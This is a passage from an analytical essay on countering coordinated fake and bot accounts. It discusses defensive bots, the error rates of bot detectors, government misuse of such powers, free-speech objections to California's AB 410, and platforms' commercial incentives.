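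The model's rules favour conspiracy theories because believers pass on only false material, while everyone else passes on both true and false material. The model also assumes that the helpful bots never make mistakes and that people trust them as much as they trust anyone else. The simulation therefore supports Ng's general argument that automation isn't inherently harmful, but it is a poor guide to how many bots a health agency should run.

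Schroeder and colleagues are much more cautious. They would allow clearly labelled defensive agents only where investigators have verified manipulation, and only under independent oversight, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They also warn that defensive agents could drown out human users if they flood a platform, which is a strong objection to any plan that depends on outnumbering hostile bots. Honest agents are also at a disadvantage because they can't impersonate people or exploit outrage as their opponents do.

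### Wrongful removal, free speech and commercial interests

Even a very accurate detector can harm many people on a large platform. Suppose a platform has 3 billion accounts, 3% of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would catch 85.5 million fake accounts and flag 29.1 million genuine ones. If flagged users have to prove who they are, people who need anonymity may give up their accounts instead. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination and to let its owner contest the decision. Disclosure is fair to users, but it also tells people who run fake accounts which ones to replace.

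Governments can misuse the same powers. A ruling party could describe an opposition movement as coordinated, or enforce the rules only against platforms that host its critics. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Independent audits would help, provided the government doesn't choose the auditors.

In the United States, critics also object that bot rules restrict free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that *AB 410*'s general disclosure requirement would violate the First Amendment, because people write bots' programs and some bots deliver their authors' words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that generative AI can produce statements no person chose, so its output is less closely tied to human expression. The committee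 added that courts tend to treat disclosure rules more leniently than other limits on speech, since the speaker can still say anything.

The committee's argument is convincing for an autonomous chatbot that poses as a voter, but less so for a program that publishes its author's own poems. Lou and colleagues add that bots can crowd out human speech, so giving bots unlimited speech rights could reduce what people can hear. This supports limiting how much bots post more than it supports labelling them, because a labelled bot can still flood a feed.

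Platforms have mixed incentives to act against fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users can't punish a platform for bots they don't notice. The California committee expects advertisers to press platforms to remove them, because advertisers want to reach real customers. But advertisers can do so only if they know how much of the activity is fake. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic, and suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude those that refuse. Exclusion would give a few large companies, some of which run competing platforms, considerable power over which platforms survive.
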